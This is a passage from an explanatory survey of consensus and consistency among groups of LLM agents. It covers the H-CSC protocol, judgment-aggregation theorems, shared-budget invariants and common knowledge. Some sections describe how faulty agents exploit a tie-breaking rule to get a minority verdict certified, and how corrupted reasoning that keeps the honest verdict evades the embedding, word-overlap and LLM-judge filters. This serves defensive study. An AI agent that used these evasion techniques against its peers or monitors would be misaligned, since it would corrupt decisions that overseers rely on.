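The preprint *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol called H-CSC. The agents write different texts, but they all compute and sign the same summary of those texts instead of comparing their decisions directly. Xu, Ounis and colleagues made all the measurements of H-CSC reported below and have not yet released their code.

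The agents in their experiments check claims about the climate against supplied evidence. Each agent's *semantic proposal* consists of the text it wrote and a record extracted from that text, with a verdict, a confidence level, the evidence cited, the reasoning and the claim. The verdict is "support", "refute" or "insufficient evidence". With t as the largest number of faulty agents (Xu and colleagues call it f), a round works as follows:

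1. The agents send their proposals to one another. The protocol assumes that all honest agents end up with the same set.
2. Each agent groups the proposals by verdict and selects the largest group. A published rule breaks ties in favour of "support", then "refute", then "insufficient evidence". If the group has fewer than 2t + 1 members, the round aborts.
3. Within this group, the agent looks for an *admissible core* of at least 2t + 1 proposals. One proposal in the core must lie within 0.65 radians, or about 37 degrees, of all the others, as measured by their embeddings.
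4. If there is a core, the agent computes a central point of its embeddings and rounds the coordinates. It then computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint of the rounded point together with the verdict, the round number and the protocol's settings.
5. If there is no core, but the leading verdict has at least one more backer than the runner-up, the digest covers only the verdict and the vote counts.

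The round has three possible outcomes. A *semantic commit* records the verdict and the summary of the core. A *verdict commit* records only the verdict. An *abort* records why the round produced neither, and honest agents also agree on that reason. Both kinds of commit need a *certificate*, a set of signatures from 2t + 1 different agents on the digest.

With ten agents and t = 2, a certificate needs five signatures. Two sets of five agents may have no member in common, so five agents do not form a quorum in the sense used for the four reviewers. Agreement depends instead on the assumption in step 1 that all honest agents have the same proposals, so that they compute the same digest and each signs only that one. But getting the same proposals to every agent is itself a consensus problem, which vector consensus solves, so H-CSC does not replace a classical protocol.

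The code also departed from step 3 by accepting chains of neighbouring proposals without checking for a proposal close to all the others. In the main experiment, 5 of the 73 cores did not meet the protocol's definition of a core.

### Four separate guarantees

Xu and colleagues distinguish four guarantees, none of which implies another.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
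| Digest agreement | Honest agents that publish a result publish the same type of result and the same digest | If all honest agents compute exactly the same numbers |
| Certificate validity | At least 2t + 1 agents signed, so at least t + 1 honest agents did | For both kinds of commit |
| Semantic proximity | The summary lies within 1.3 radians of every honest proposal in the core | For semantic commits whose core meets the definition |
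| Verdict correctness | More honest agents proposed this verdict than any other | Guaranteed only if the verdict leads by more than t |

Digest agreement is fragile because any difference in the input produces a different digest. When Xu and colleagues recomputed their embeddings in a second software environment, some coordinates differed by up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, while the protocol rounds to steps of 10⁻⁶. Their model of rounding errors implies that, even with an average difference of 10⁻⁸, two machines would produce the same digest in fewer than one round in a hundred. Rounding to steps of 0.01 would raise the match rate to about 97 per cent, but it could move the summary by a fifth of the permitted radius. Word overlap avoids the problem because software can compute it exactly.

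Semantic proximity resembles convex-hull validity in keeping the result near honest proposals, but its bound of 1.3 radians, about 74 degrees, is loose. Verdict correctness compares the verdict with the honest agents' proposals, which may themselves be false.

### A certified minority verdict

In one round of their experiment with ten agents, Xu and colleagues found that the eight honest agents split five to three, and the two faulty agents turned the minority verdict into a certified decision.

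| Verdict | Honest agents | Faulty agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Support | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The published rule broke the tie in favour of "support". The "support" group had exactly the five members required, and their embeddings were close enough to form an admissible core. The protocol therefore issued a semantic commit for "support", although two of the core's five members were faulty.

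Digest agreement holds because every honest agent applies the same rule to the same proposals. Certificate validity holds because five agents signed, three of them honest. Semantic proximity holds because the summary is close to the three honest proposals in the core. Only verdict correctness fails, because the agreed verdict was not "insufficient evidence", which most honest agents had proposed and which was also the reference answer in the dataset.

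The attackers would have needed a third faulty agent to win the vote outright. Two were enough because they could force a tie, which the tie-breaking rule resolved in their favor. The protocol required a lead of at least one vote for a verdict commit, but it tried the semantic commit first and did not check for a lead there.

A lead of more than t votes rules out this kind of failure. Suppose the winning verdict leads another by m votes. At most t of its backers are faulty, so removing the faulty votes reduces its lead by at most t. The lead among honest agents is therefore at least m − t, which is positive when m > t. In the example, t was 2 and the lead was 0, so a rule requiring a lead of at least 3 would have aborted the round.

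A smaller lead gives no such guarantee. Suppose four honest agents vote "insufficient evidence", three vote "support" and one votes "refute". If two faulty agents also vote "support", it wins five to four, although it came second among the honest agents.

Requiring a larger lead means fewer rounds end in a decision. The table shows the share of 50 tasks on which H-CSC committed when the faulty agents could read the honest proposals before writing their own, and when they could not.

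| Lead required for both kinds of commit | Faulty agents write blind | Faulty agents read first |
|---|---|---|
| None for semantic commits, one for verdict commits (original) | 90% | 92% |
| One vote | 88% | 92% |
| Two votes | 86% | 84% |
| Three votes (more than t) | 72% | 64% |

Xu and colleagues recommend a lead of one vote. This blocks the tie-break attack, and it removed the only commit in either setting that contradicted the honest agents. Fifty tasks are too few to show that such errors would stay rare, and only the last row has a proof.

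### What the containment lemma rules out

A large enough core also guarantees verdict correctness. If the core contains more than (n + t)/2 proposals, most honest agents must have proposed its verdict. With ten agents and t = 2, the core needs at least seven proposals.

The *containment lemma* shows that such a core adds nothing to the safety of the verdict. Every member of the core has the same verdict, so if the core has seven members, at most three agents can have proposed anything else. The verdict then leads by at least four votes, which is more than t. In general, a core larger than (n + t)/2 leaves fewer than (n − t)/2 agents for any other verdict, so the lead is greater than

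> (n + t)/2 − (n − t)/2 = t.

Whenever the core is large enough to guarantee the verdict, counting labels would therefore have guaranteed it too. A protocol that compares meaning within a verdict group cannot commit on more rounds than a signed majority vote with the same guarantee, and it commits to the same verdicts. In the experiment, the two methods committed on the same tasks, as the lemma requires, and a larger experiment could not show a difference between them.

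Under the lemma, recording the reasons for a verdict or filtering out bad reasoning could still help. The lemma assumes that agents first choose from a fixed list of verdicts, so it does not apply to a group that must agree on a free-text repair plan with no label attached.

A semantic commit also did not indicate that the verdict was right. When the faulty agents wrote blind, 27 per cent of semantic commits contradicted the dataset's reference answer, compared with 12.5 per cent of verdict commits. The rounds may have differed in difficulty, so this does not show that checking meaning makes verdicts worse.

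### Measurements of the filters

The admissible core is meant to exclude an agent that supports the group's verdict with corrupted reasoning. An earlier version of the preprint could not test this because its attackers always argued for a different verdict, which placed them outside the group that the protocol searches for a core.

Xu and colleagues therefore created attacks that keep the honest verdict and cite only real evidence. A *scope shift* widens or narrows a conclusion, for example by changing a time span. A *reasoning substitution* replaces the argument with one that the evidence doesn't support. Half of the attacks also imitated the honest agents' style. The table shows the share of attacks each filter caught when its threshold allowed it to reject 5 per cent of honest proposals.

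| Filter | Scope shift | Scope shift, imitating | Reasoning substitution | Reasoning substitution, imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0% | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Word overlap | 38% | 40% | 80% | 68% |
| Overlap of cited evidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 30% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The judge's results come from only 10 tasks with 40 attacks, and the other results come from 50 tasks with 200 attacks and 400 honest proposals. The word filter measures how far a proposal departs from the words that more than half of the other proposals use. It scored an attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest proposal 86 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 74 per cent for embeddings and 50 per cent for guessing.

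Embeddings did badly because honest agents differed so much from one another. In the 10-task pilot, half of the honest proposals lay more than 0.53 radians from their common centre, and a tenth lay more than 0.99 radians away. The typical attack lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians away, depending on its type. A radius small enough to exclude the attacks would also exclude many honest agents. It would not protect the group either, because the protocol would then fall back to a verdict commit, which doesn't check the reasoning. In the pilot, H-CSC committed on all ten tasks under both styles of attack, and corrupted reasoning entered every committed summary.

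Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter can work when honest agents write such varied free text. Their own word filter caught up to 80 per cent of attacks, which contradicts the broadest form of this claim, but it may not work as well in other groups. The honest agents all ran GPT-4o mini, which probably made their vocabulary unusually uniform, and the attackers didn't know about the filter. The filter would miss an attacker that used the honest agents' words but reversed the relation between them, for example by changing "the parser crashes the logger" to "the logger crashes the parser".

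Another of their experiments suggests how much the word filter depends on shared wording. In it, an auditor has the signed record of a decision but no longer has the agents' texts, perhaps because the organisation had to delete them. The auditor receives a statement of what the group concluded and must decide whether it is faithful. Many of the faithful statements deliberately avoided the original wording. The embedding summary ranked a false statement as more suspicious than a faithful one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a word-based summary. A digest of the texts alone was useless, because it cannot be used to measure how similar two texts are. Even the embedding summary caught only 21 per cent of false statements at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

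### The effect of a tighter output format

Agents also differ less when they have less freedom in how they write. Xu and colleagues had agents answer the same eight tasks in three formats: free text, a record with fixed fields and no prose, and a reply of at most six words.

| Format | Typical honest distance (radians) | Distance containing 90% of honest proposals | Typical attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
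| Free text | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed fields | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Short answer | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

With short answers, the typical distance for honest proposals fell to about a twentieth of its free-text value, while the distance for attacks did not change. The typical attack therefore lay clearly outside the range of most honest proposals. Xu and colleagues infer that the output format determines whether semantic agreement is feasible.

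The evidence that short answers improve detection is weaker. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, moving from free text to short answers raised the share of attacks that embeddings caught from 38 to 50 per cent, but lowered the share that word overlap caught from 81 to 50 per cent. Each format had 16 attacks, so the gain for embeddings was two attacks. The short answers were also so nearly identical that comparing the strings would have been enough. This favours giving the reviewers a short list of permitted verdicts and reason codes, although they couldn't then report a reason that isn't on the list.

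### What other systems certify

Two related papers also use the terminology of quorums and Byzantine faults. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a panel of models approves changes to cloud infrastructure before they take effect. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, which weights agents' answers by confidence. The table compares what someone could check after a decision.

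| System | What its record establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| H-CSC, semantic commit | Enough agents signed this verdict and this summary of their reasoning | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| H-CSC, verdict commit | Enough agents signed this verdict | Whether they had compatible reasons |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | The prescribed panel approved this exact change on this exact evidence | Whether the change is safe, and whether the panel's reasons match |
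| CP-WBFT | Nothing, since it returns an answer without a certificate | Whether the answer is right and who supported it |

In Semantic Quorum Assurance, a trusted program called the gate carries out a change only if the panel's votes meet six conditions:

1. A fixed algorithm chose the panel, and the gate gets the same panel when it reruns the algorithm.
2. No two members have shown too strong a tendency to make the same mistakes.
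3. The approvals add up to a threshold, which rises with the possible damage. Each approval counts as the member's authority multiplied by a confidence score based on its past reliability.
4. No member with a critical role, such as security auditor, rejects the change with high confidence.
5. Every signature is valid.
6. Every vote refers to the same change, the same evidence and the current state of the system.

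He and Yu prove that no change can bypass these conditions, provided that nobody has compromised the gate, the keys or the list of validators. They use tests to estimate the risk that an approved change is unsafe, but do not prove that it is safe. The panel members never have to agree with one another, because a single gate makes the decision. One may approve a change because a backup exists and another because it believes the data are worthless.

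The condition on shared mistakes covers errors that the limit t leaves out. A validator that sincerely misjudges a change still counts as correct, and all the correct validators on a panel can make the same error. On held-out synthetic scenarios, a single agent checking its own proposal approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, a panel of identical models approved 21 per cent, and the full system approved 0.3 per cent. The identical panel used a compact model, so its poor result may be partly due to a weaker model as well as a lack of diversity. When He and Yu simulated perfectly correlated errors, the full system's approval rate for unsafe changes rose to 8.4 per cent.

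CP-WBFT measures confidence by asking the model for a number or by applying a small trained classifier to the model's internal activations. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, breaking ties by number of supporters. In a fully connected group, one very confident agent can therefore overrule six others.

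Zheng and colleagues report that, with the classifier, groups of seven chose the right answer every time, even with six Byzantine members. This does not contradict the classical limit of fewer than a third faulty members, because the "Byzantine" agents were merely weaker models answering as well as they could. For each task, the researchers chose ten problems that separated the strong model from the weak one. Exactly one in seven answers was right before the agents exchanged them, so the classifier only had to identify the stronger model. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, fully connected groups were right on 90 per cent of the arithmetic problems but only 30 per cent of the safety questions. Lee and colleagues object that relying on stated confidence assumes that faulty agents report it honestly.

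## Consistency across linked decisions

A group of agents can agree on each of several linked decisions, yet those decisions may still conflict. Designers use *consistency* for two requirements, and a group can meet one while violating the other. Logical consistency means that the group's answers to connected questions do not contradict one another. Consistency of order and shared state means that decisions drawing on the same resource, such as a budget or a set of files, have the same effect as if the agents had made them one at a time.

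### Three votes that contradict each other

Suppose three reviewers, all correct, answer three questions about a change: whether the tests are adequate, whether the risk is acceptable, and whether to merge. They all accept that merging is right exactly when the tests are adequate and the risk is acceptable. *Judgment aggregation* is the study of votes on connected questions like these. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, define its main terms in logical notation, and in words they come to this:

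- The *agenda* is the set of yes-or-no questions, here T (tests adequate), R (risk acceptable) and M (merge).
- A *judgment set* is one agent's answers to all of them.
- The *integrity constraint* is a formula that every acceptable judgment set must satisfy. Here it is M ↔ (T ∧ R), which means that M holds exactly when T and R both do. Four of the eight possible combinations of answers satisfy it.
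- An *aggregation rule* turns the agents' judgment sets into a judgment set for the group.

Logical consistency requires the group's judgment set to satisfy the constraint whenever every agent's judgment set does. Majority voting on each question does not guarantee this.

| | Tests adequate | Risk acceptable | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
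| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each reviewer is consistent, the group accepts both reasons for merging but still refuses to merge. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. It first attracted attention in law, where a court may have to find a defendant liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) describes a real instance, the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*, where the justices had to decide whether a confession was coerced, whether it affected the trial, and whether to revise the trial.

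List and Pettit (2002) describe a more extreme conflict in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees will give up a pay rise for a safety measure only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore has a two-to-one majority, but all three employees reject the sacrifice.

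The requirements on a single decision do not prevent this inconsistency. The reviewers could run a perfect consensus protocol on each question, and each majority answer would come from a correct reviewer, so correct-proposal validity would hold for all three decisions. The designer can prevent the inconsistency by having the reviewers run the protocol once, on whole judgment sets. Correct-proposal validity then makes the group adopt some correct reviewer's complete set, which is consistent. But a judgment set has four possible values instead of two, so tolerating one Byzantine fault under partial synchrony takes six members instead of four.

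### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. Their theorem concerns any agenda that contains two independent propositions P and Q, their conjunction P ∧ Q, and its negation. In the example, P is "the tests are adequate", Q is "the risk is acceptable", and P ∧ Q is "merge". The theorem places three conditions on the aggregation rule:

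- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every combination of rational judgment sets.
- *Anonymity*: the result does not change if the agents swap judgment sets.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the agents' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A judgment set is rational if it is complete (it contains each proposition on the agenda or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others it contains). For groups of two or more, no rule that meets the three conditions on aggregation always produces a rational judgment set.

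The table above is enough for the proof. By systematicity, whether the rule accepts a proposition can depend only on who supports it, and by anonymity, only on how many do. "Tests adequate", "risk acceptable" and "do not merge" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or none.

1. If it accepts all three, closure makes it accept "merge" as well, because the first two imply it. The group then accepts both "merge" and "do not merge".
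2. If it accepts none, completeness makes it accept "merge", because it has not accepted "do not merge". But "merge" implies "tests adequate", which the rule has just rejected.

For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add pairs of agents, one accepting everything and one rejecting everything, which keeps the three counts equal. In an even group, "merge" and "do not merge" can have equal support, in which case the rule must accept both or neither.

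The proof never mentions a majority, so replacing it with a two-thirds threshold or any other count cannot help. Its force comes from systematicity, which stops the rule from treating "merge" as a consequence of the other two answers. List and Pettit themselves call this condition demanding. A designer might hope to escape by using a different threshold for each question, but a newer theorem restricts that option too. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, require only that the answer to each question depend on the agents' answers to that question, so the questions may have different rules. They keep the first two conditions and a rational result, and add two mild ones:

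- If the group splits into two camps, each with its own judgment set, and the camps exchange sets, the winning camp stays the same.
- The result does not change when an agent adopts it as its own view.

The impossibility returns whenever three or more questions are connected in a way that does not reduce to links between pairs.

This result also applies to numbers. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must equal the product of the first two. The median estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, but the first two multiply to 2,756 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since the first two multiply to 3,090 billion while the average total is about 3,016 billion. The median was a safe choice for reviewers agreeing on one number, but taking the median of each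 of several connected numbers can produce a combination that no reviewer would accept.

### Constraints that majority voting respects

Some integrity constraints cause no trouble. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, identifies them by rewriting the constraint as a list of "or" statements that must all hold. The reviewers' constraint becomes:

1. Do not merge, or the tests are adequate.
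2. Do not merge, or the risk is acceptable.
3. Merge, or the tests are inadequate, or the risk is unacceptable.

Grandi proves that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting always respects a constraint if and only if the constraint is equivalent to a list of statements with at most two parts each. The limit is two because any two majorities share a voter, which is also why quorums work. The group breaks a two-part statement only if one majority rejects the first part and another rejects the second. A voter in both majorities must have rejected both parts and so broken the constraint alone. Three majorities need not share a voter, and the three in the table don't, so the third statement can fail.

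A designer who drops the third statement can therefore keep majority voting. Adequate tests and acceptable risk would then permit a merge but not require it, so "yes, yes, no" would mean that the group declined a change it was free to accept. The vote could still never merge a change whose tests the majority considers inadequate, and for many purposes only that half of the constraint matters. However, an author may get no reason when the group rejects a change.

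### Three ways out, on the same votes

If the full constraint must hold, the group has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. Under a *premise-based* rule, reviewers vote by majority on the tests and the risk, and the results determine the verdict. Under a *conclusion-based* rule, they vote only on whether to merge. A *distance-based* rule selects the consistent judgment set that differs least from the reviewers' sets, counting one point for each answer on which a reviewer differs.

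| Rule | Tests adequate | Risk acceptable | Merge | What the group loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | Two of three reviewers opposed merging |
| Conclusion-based | no answer | no answer | no | The group has no agreed reason |
| Distance-based | tie | tie | tie | The votes don't determine a result |

The three reviewers' sets tie because each has a total distance of 4, matching its owner exactly and differing from each of the other two reviewers on two answers. Answering "no" to everything has a distance of 5. A larger group can break the tie in either direction. If three of seven reviewers hold reviewer 1's view and two hold each of the others, the result is to merge. If three hold reviewer 2's view instead, and two hold each of the others, the result is to accept the tests, reject the risk and not merge.

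Distance-based rules satisfy anonymity and give complete answers, but they let answers on one question affect the result on another. They can also be slow, since three questions leave four consistent sets to compare but thirty independent questions leave about a billion. Slavkovik (2016) warns in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that aggregating judgments is computationally expensive in general. There is also no single obvious rule of this kind. In an example from Lang and colleagues with 17 voters and five questions, the distance-based rule accepts all five propositions, while a rule that fixes the best-supported answers first and skips any that would cause a contradiction rejects three of them.

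Whether the group votes on the premises or on the conclusion affects accuracy as well as fairness. Suppose each of the three reviewers judges each premise correctly 60 per cent of the time, makes its errors independently, and derives its answer on merging from those judgments. The chance that the group merges is then as follows.

| What is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Tests adequate and risk acceptable | 42% | 30% |
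| Only one of the two | 23% | 15% |
| Neither | 12% | 7% |

The premise-based rule accepts more good changes and more bad ones, so the conclusion-based rule suits a group for which accepting a bad change is much worse than rejecting a good one. In a very large group of such reviewers, when both premises hold, about 60 per cent accept each premise but only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6) would merge. The premise-based rule is then almost always right, the conclusion-based rule is almost always wrong, and voting on all three questions almost always produces a contradiction. Dietrich and List prove that contradictions disappear as a group grows if its members are independent, equally accurate and right more than half the time on *every* question. To be right more than half the time about merging, these reviewers would need about 71 per cent accuracy on each premise.

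Other ways around the impossibility result change the group or its standards. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) restricts the combinations of views that the rule must handle. Suppose the reviewers can be ordered in a line so that, on every question, those answering "yes" are on one side and those answering "no" are on the other. With an odd number of reviewers, majority voting then gives the judgment set of the middle reviewer, which is consistent. The three reviewers cannot be ordered this way, but they could be if reviewer 3 came to reject the risk as well, and the group would then adopt reviewer 2's view. Discussion might bring this about, but it has also led language models to agree more closely on worse answers.

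A high threshold also keeps the group's answers consistent, but it leaves some questions unanswered. List and Pettit cite a result that the group's answers to k questions are consistent if each answer needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the agents. With three questions and four reviewers, each answer needs three votes. Each accepted answer then has at most one dissenter, so three accepted answers have at most three dissenters in total, and at least one of the four reviewers holds all three answers.

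Porello's *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics* (2017) keeps majority voting but judges the group's answers by a weaker logic than the members' own. This logic has two kinds of "and": one requires a single coalition to support both parts, while the other allows a different coalition for each. Only reviewer 1 supports both premises, so under the stricter "and" the majority does not accept "tests adequate and risk acceptable", and its refusal to merge is consistent. The logic describes the group's position accurately, but it still gives a maintainer no clear answer about whether the change met the group's own standard.

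### Panels of language models

Several systems already have language models vote question by question. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges and takes their majority verdict on each assertion. It reports that GPT and Claude agree on 88.9 per cent of the verdicts. Such agreement gives some confidence in each verdict, but when assertions are connected, it doesn't show that the majority verdicts are consistent with each other.

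Majority voting can also remove a warning that evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three model judges wrongly committed to one side of a claim. The judges were unanimous in 14 cases, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side.

Shared errors complicate any prediction from the theory. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that the errors of nine language-model judges are so strongly correlated that the panel amounts to about two independent votes. Such a panel should contradict itself less often than an independent one, since identical judgment sets have a consistent majority, but it gains little accuracy from its size. All this evidence concerns questions asked one at a time. Nobody appears to have tested directly how often groups of language models contradict themselves on logically connected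 questions, or which aggregation rule works best for them. Even for voters in general, *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) observes that the likelihood of the paradox under realistic models has received too little attention.

### The order of decisions

Groups often answer connected questions weeks apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. A simple way to stay consistent is to treat earlier decisions as fixed and vote only on what they leave open. For the three reviewers, the result then depends on the order of the questions:

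- Tests, then risk: both pass, so the group must merge.
- Tests, then merging: the tests pass and the merge fails, so the group must call the risk unacceptable.
- Risk, then merging: the risk passes and the merge fails, so the group must call the tests inadequate.

These are the same three judgment sets that tied under the distance-based rule. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses the verdict, and agents that apply the decisions in different orders may reach different verdicts from the same votes.

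Requiring a *total order* of decisions prevents the second problem. Suppose every agent keeps a log of the group's decisions in the order it applies them. At any moment, the logs of any two correct agents must be identical, or one must be the beginning of the other. An agent may lag behind, but it may not skip an entry or swap two. A group can build such a log by running a consensus protocol for each entry in turn. The log then has the same limits as consensus, and may stop growing on an asynchronous network.

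*Linearizability* requires each operation that reads or changes shared data to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end, and every result to fit the order of those instants. If one agent finishes recording a payment at 10:00 and another starts reading the balance at 10:01, the second agent must see the payment. A total order alone doesn't guarantee this, because an agent may read an old balance from its own log if that log lags behind.

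### Two groups and one budget

A budget can act as an integrity constraint. In Grandi's example, three voters each approve a different two of three projects, so all three projects win a majority, but the budget covers only two. If each project costs 40 and the budget is 100, each voter approves 80 of spending and the group approves 120. If there are instead two purchases of 60 each, majority voting by a single group stays within the budget as long as each voter does, because majorities for both purchases would share at least one voter, who would have approved 120.

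Suppose groups A and B have no voter in common but share a budget of 100, and each considers a purchase of 60.

| Step | Event | Total approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group A reads that 0 is spent | 0 |
| 2 | Group B reads that 0 is spent | 0 |
| 3 | Group A finds that 0 + 60 ≤ 100 and approves | 60 |
| 4 | Group B finds that 0 + 60 ≤ 100 and approves | 120 |

Both groups reach agreement, both terminate, and each decision passes the check that it fits the budget. The fault lies in the gap between checking and approving. The designer needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. If a and b are the amounts that the two groups have approved, it is

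> a + b ≤ 100.

The invariant holds at the start, when both amounts are zero. To preserve it, every step that approves an amount x must require a + b + x ≤ 100 at the moment of approval.

Neither of the two ordering requirements is enough without this check. All the agents could hold the same log, and it could still contain two approvals of 60. Every read and write in the table could also be linearizable, since both groups correctly read zero at the time. The groups need a single operation, "reserve 60 if at least 60 remains", that nothing can interrupt. In a common log, each agent can apply the same test when it reaches an entry. The first request for 60 passes, the second fails, and every correct agent reaches the same result because it has the same earlier entries.

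Keeping linked decisions consistent means that a group can no longer always decide by itself. Suppose A and B could each approve 60 without hearing from the other or from a common ledger. If the network delayed all messages between them, both would approve, and the total would be 120. Any protocol that protects the budget must therefore make at least one of them wait, and the wait may be long if the connection fails.

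Dividing the budget in advance avoids the wait. If each group gets 50, they never need to communicate, and the invariant holds because their limits add up to 100. But neither group can then make a purchase of 60, even if the other spends nothing. As a compromise, each group can spend freely within its share and ask the other for a transfer when it needs more. A purchase of 30 by each group would require no messages, while a single purchase of 60 would require a transfer of 10, which the other group must deduct from its own limit before the first group uses it.

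### Language models that share state

Language-model agents make the gap between checking and acting much longer. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that a database transaction takes milliseconds, while an agent may think for minutes after it reads something. The value it read stays in its context, so it keeps reasoning from that value after another agent has changed the original. Shared state also includes more than files and balances. *Position* (2026), which calls for more attention to these problems in multi-agent systems, counts an agent's mailbox as shared state because other agents can write to it.

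Lyu and colleagues measured a failure on a live cluster, a set of machines that run services together. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its program. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service was running. A listed the services before the copy existed. B then read the faulty version and created the copy from it, and A repaired only the services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release.

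If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had finished first, A would have found the copy and repaired it. The result therefore violates *serializability*, which requires a concurrent run to have the same outcome as some order in which each agent does its whole task before the next one starts. Serializability would also protect the budget, because it covers whole tasks, whereas linearizability covers single operations. The second group would check the balance after the first had spent its 60. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, but separating their changes did not help, because the error came from what B read.

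Databases have two classical ways to enforce serializability. With *locking*, an agent reserves whatever it reads or changes until it finishes, and others wait. With *optimistic control*, agents work freely, but an agent must start again if its information is out of date by the time it finishes. Lyu and colleagues compared both with their own system, CoAgent, on ten tasks designed to cause conflicts.

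| Method | Speed relative to one agent at a time | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | fast | Passed only 13% of trials |
| Locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the token cost |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Correctness within 5% of one at a time, 1.15 times the token cost |

(A deadlock occurs when agents wait for each other's locks and none can continue.) Under these conditions, the classical methods lose nearly all the time that working in parallel was meant to save. CoAgent sets an order for the agents at the start and lets them work simultaneously. When a change affects something an agent has read, CoAgent notifies that agent, which decides whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected steps. Ordinary code undoes and reorders changes that were applied in the wrong order.

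CoAgent's guarantee depends on a notified agent correctly identifying what the change affects. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek v4 flash misjudged the relevance of a notification in 5 per cent of trials. The guarantee also applies only once all the work has finished. Before then, two agents could each spend 60 and CoAgent could undo one payment afterwards, which is acceptable for a refundable order but not for money that nobody can recover. For a hard limit, it is better for the group to decide first and then have ordinary code reserve the amount. The reservation takes an instant, and the group has to reconsider only if it fails.

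*S-Bus* (2026) describes software that applies optimistic control to text shared by language models. It handles cases where two agents read the same version of a document and both save changes based on it. If both budget groups read version 7 of a ledger, the first approval creates version 8, and the software rejects the second because it still refers to version 7. Tests covering 884,110 saved changes found no data corruption of the kind they looked for. The guarantee covers only reads the software can observe, so a group that relies on a balance remembered from an earlier conversation could escape the check. *S-Bus* treats whether the resulting text is coherent as a separate question, which version numbers cannot answer.

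In the CoAgent failure, each agent worked alone on its own task. No published experiment seems to have two groups of language models control a shared budget while each group makes its own joint decision. The reservation rule would protect the budget whatever the models did, as long as every payment had to go through it. No one has measured how much time the groups would lose to refused reservations and repeated deliberation.

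## Shared knowledge and joint commitment

Two groups that share a budget can stay within it without knowing anything about each other, as long as ordinary code checks every payment. Agents can also reach the same decision without such knowledge. If four reviewers separately examine a change and each decides "merge", agreement, termination and validity all hold. But no reviewer knows what the others decided, and none has a reason to warn the others if the merge later fails. It seems wrong to call this a joint decision. Researchers have proposed two things that may be missing, knowledge of one another's decisions and commitment to a common goal.

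### What everyone knows

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define what an agent knows by its history, which consists of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received so far, with their times if it has a clock. The agent *knows* a fact if the fact is true at every point, in every possible run of the system, where the agent has that same history. Reviewer 1 therefore knows that reviewer 2 has decided "merge" only if reviewer 2 has done so at every point where reviewer 1 has the same history. Under this definition, an agent can know only what is true, and it need not be aware of everything it knows.

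For a group and a fact φ (phi), the definitions build on one another:

Eφ means that every agent in the group knows φ. E²φ means that every agent in the group knows that Eφ holds. Cφ means that every statement in the infinite sequence Eφ, E²φ, E³φ, … holds.

Cφ means that φ is *common knowledge*. It is much stronger than Eφ, as a puzzle about muddy children shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, and both always answer "no".

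Now suppose he first announces to both of them that at least one child is muddy. They already knew this, but Alice can now reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered "yes" to the first question. Bob answered "no", so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both children answer "yes" the second time. Telling each child in private would not have helped, because Alice's argument depends on her knowing that Bob knows at least one child is muddy.

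This problem arises when each agent has its own memory and learns about the others through messages. Agents whose knowledge rests entirely on a common memory avoid it because, as Halpern and Moses point out, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge.

### The two generals

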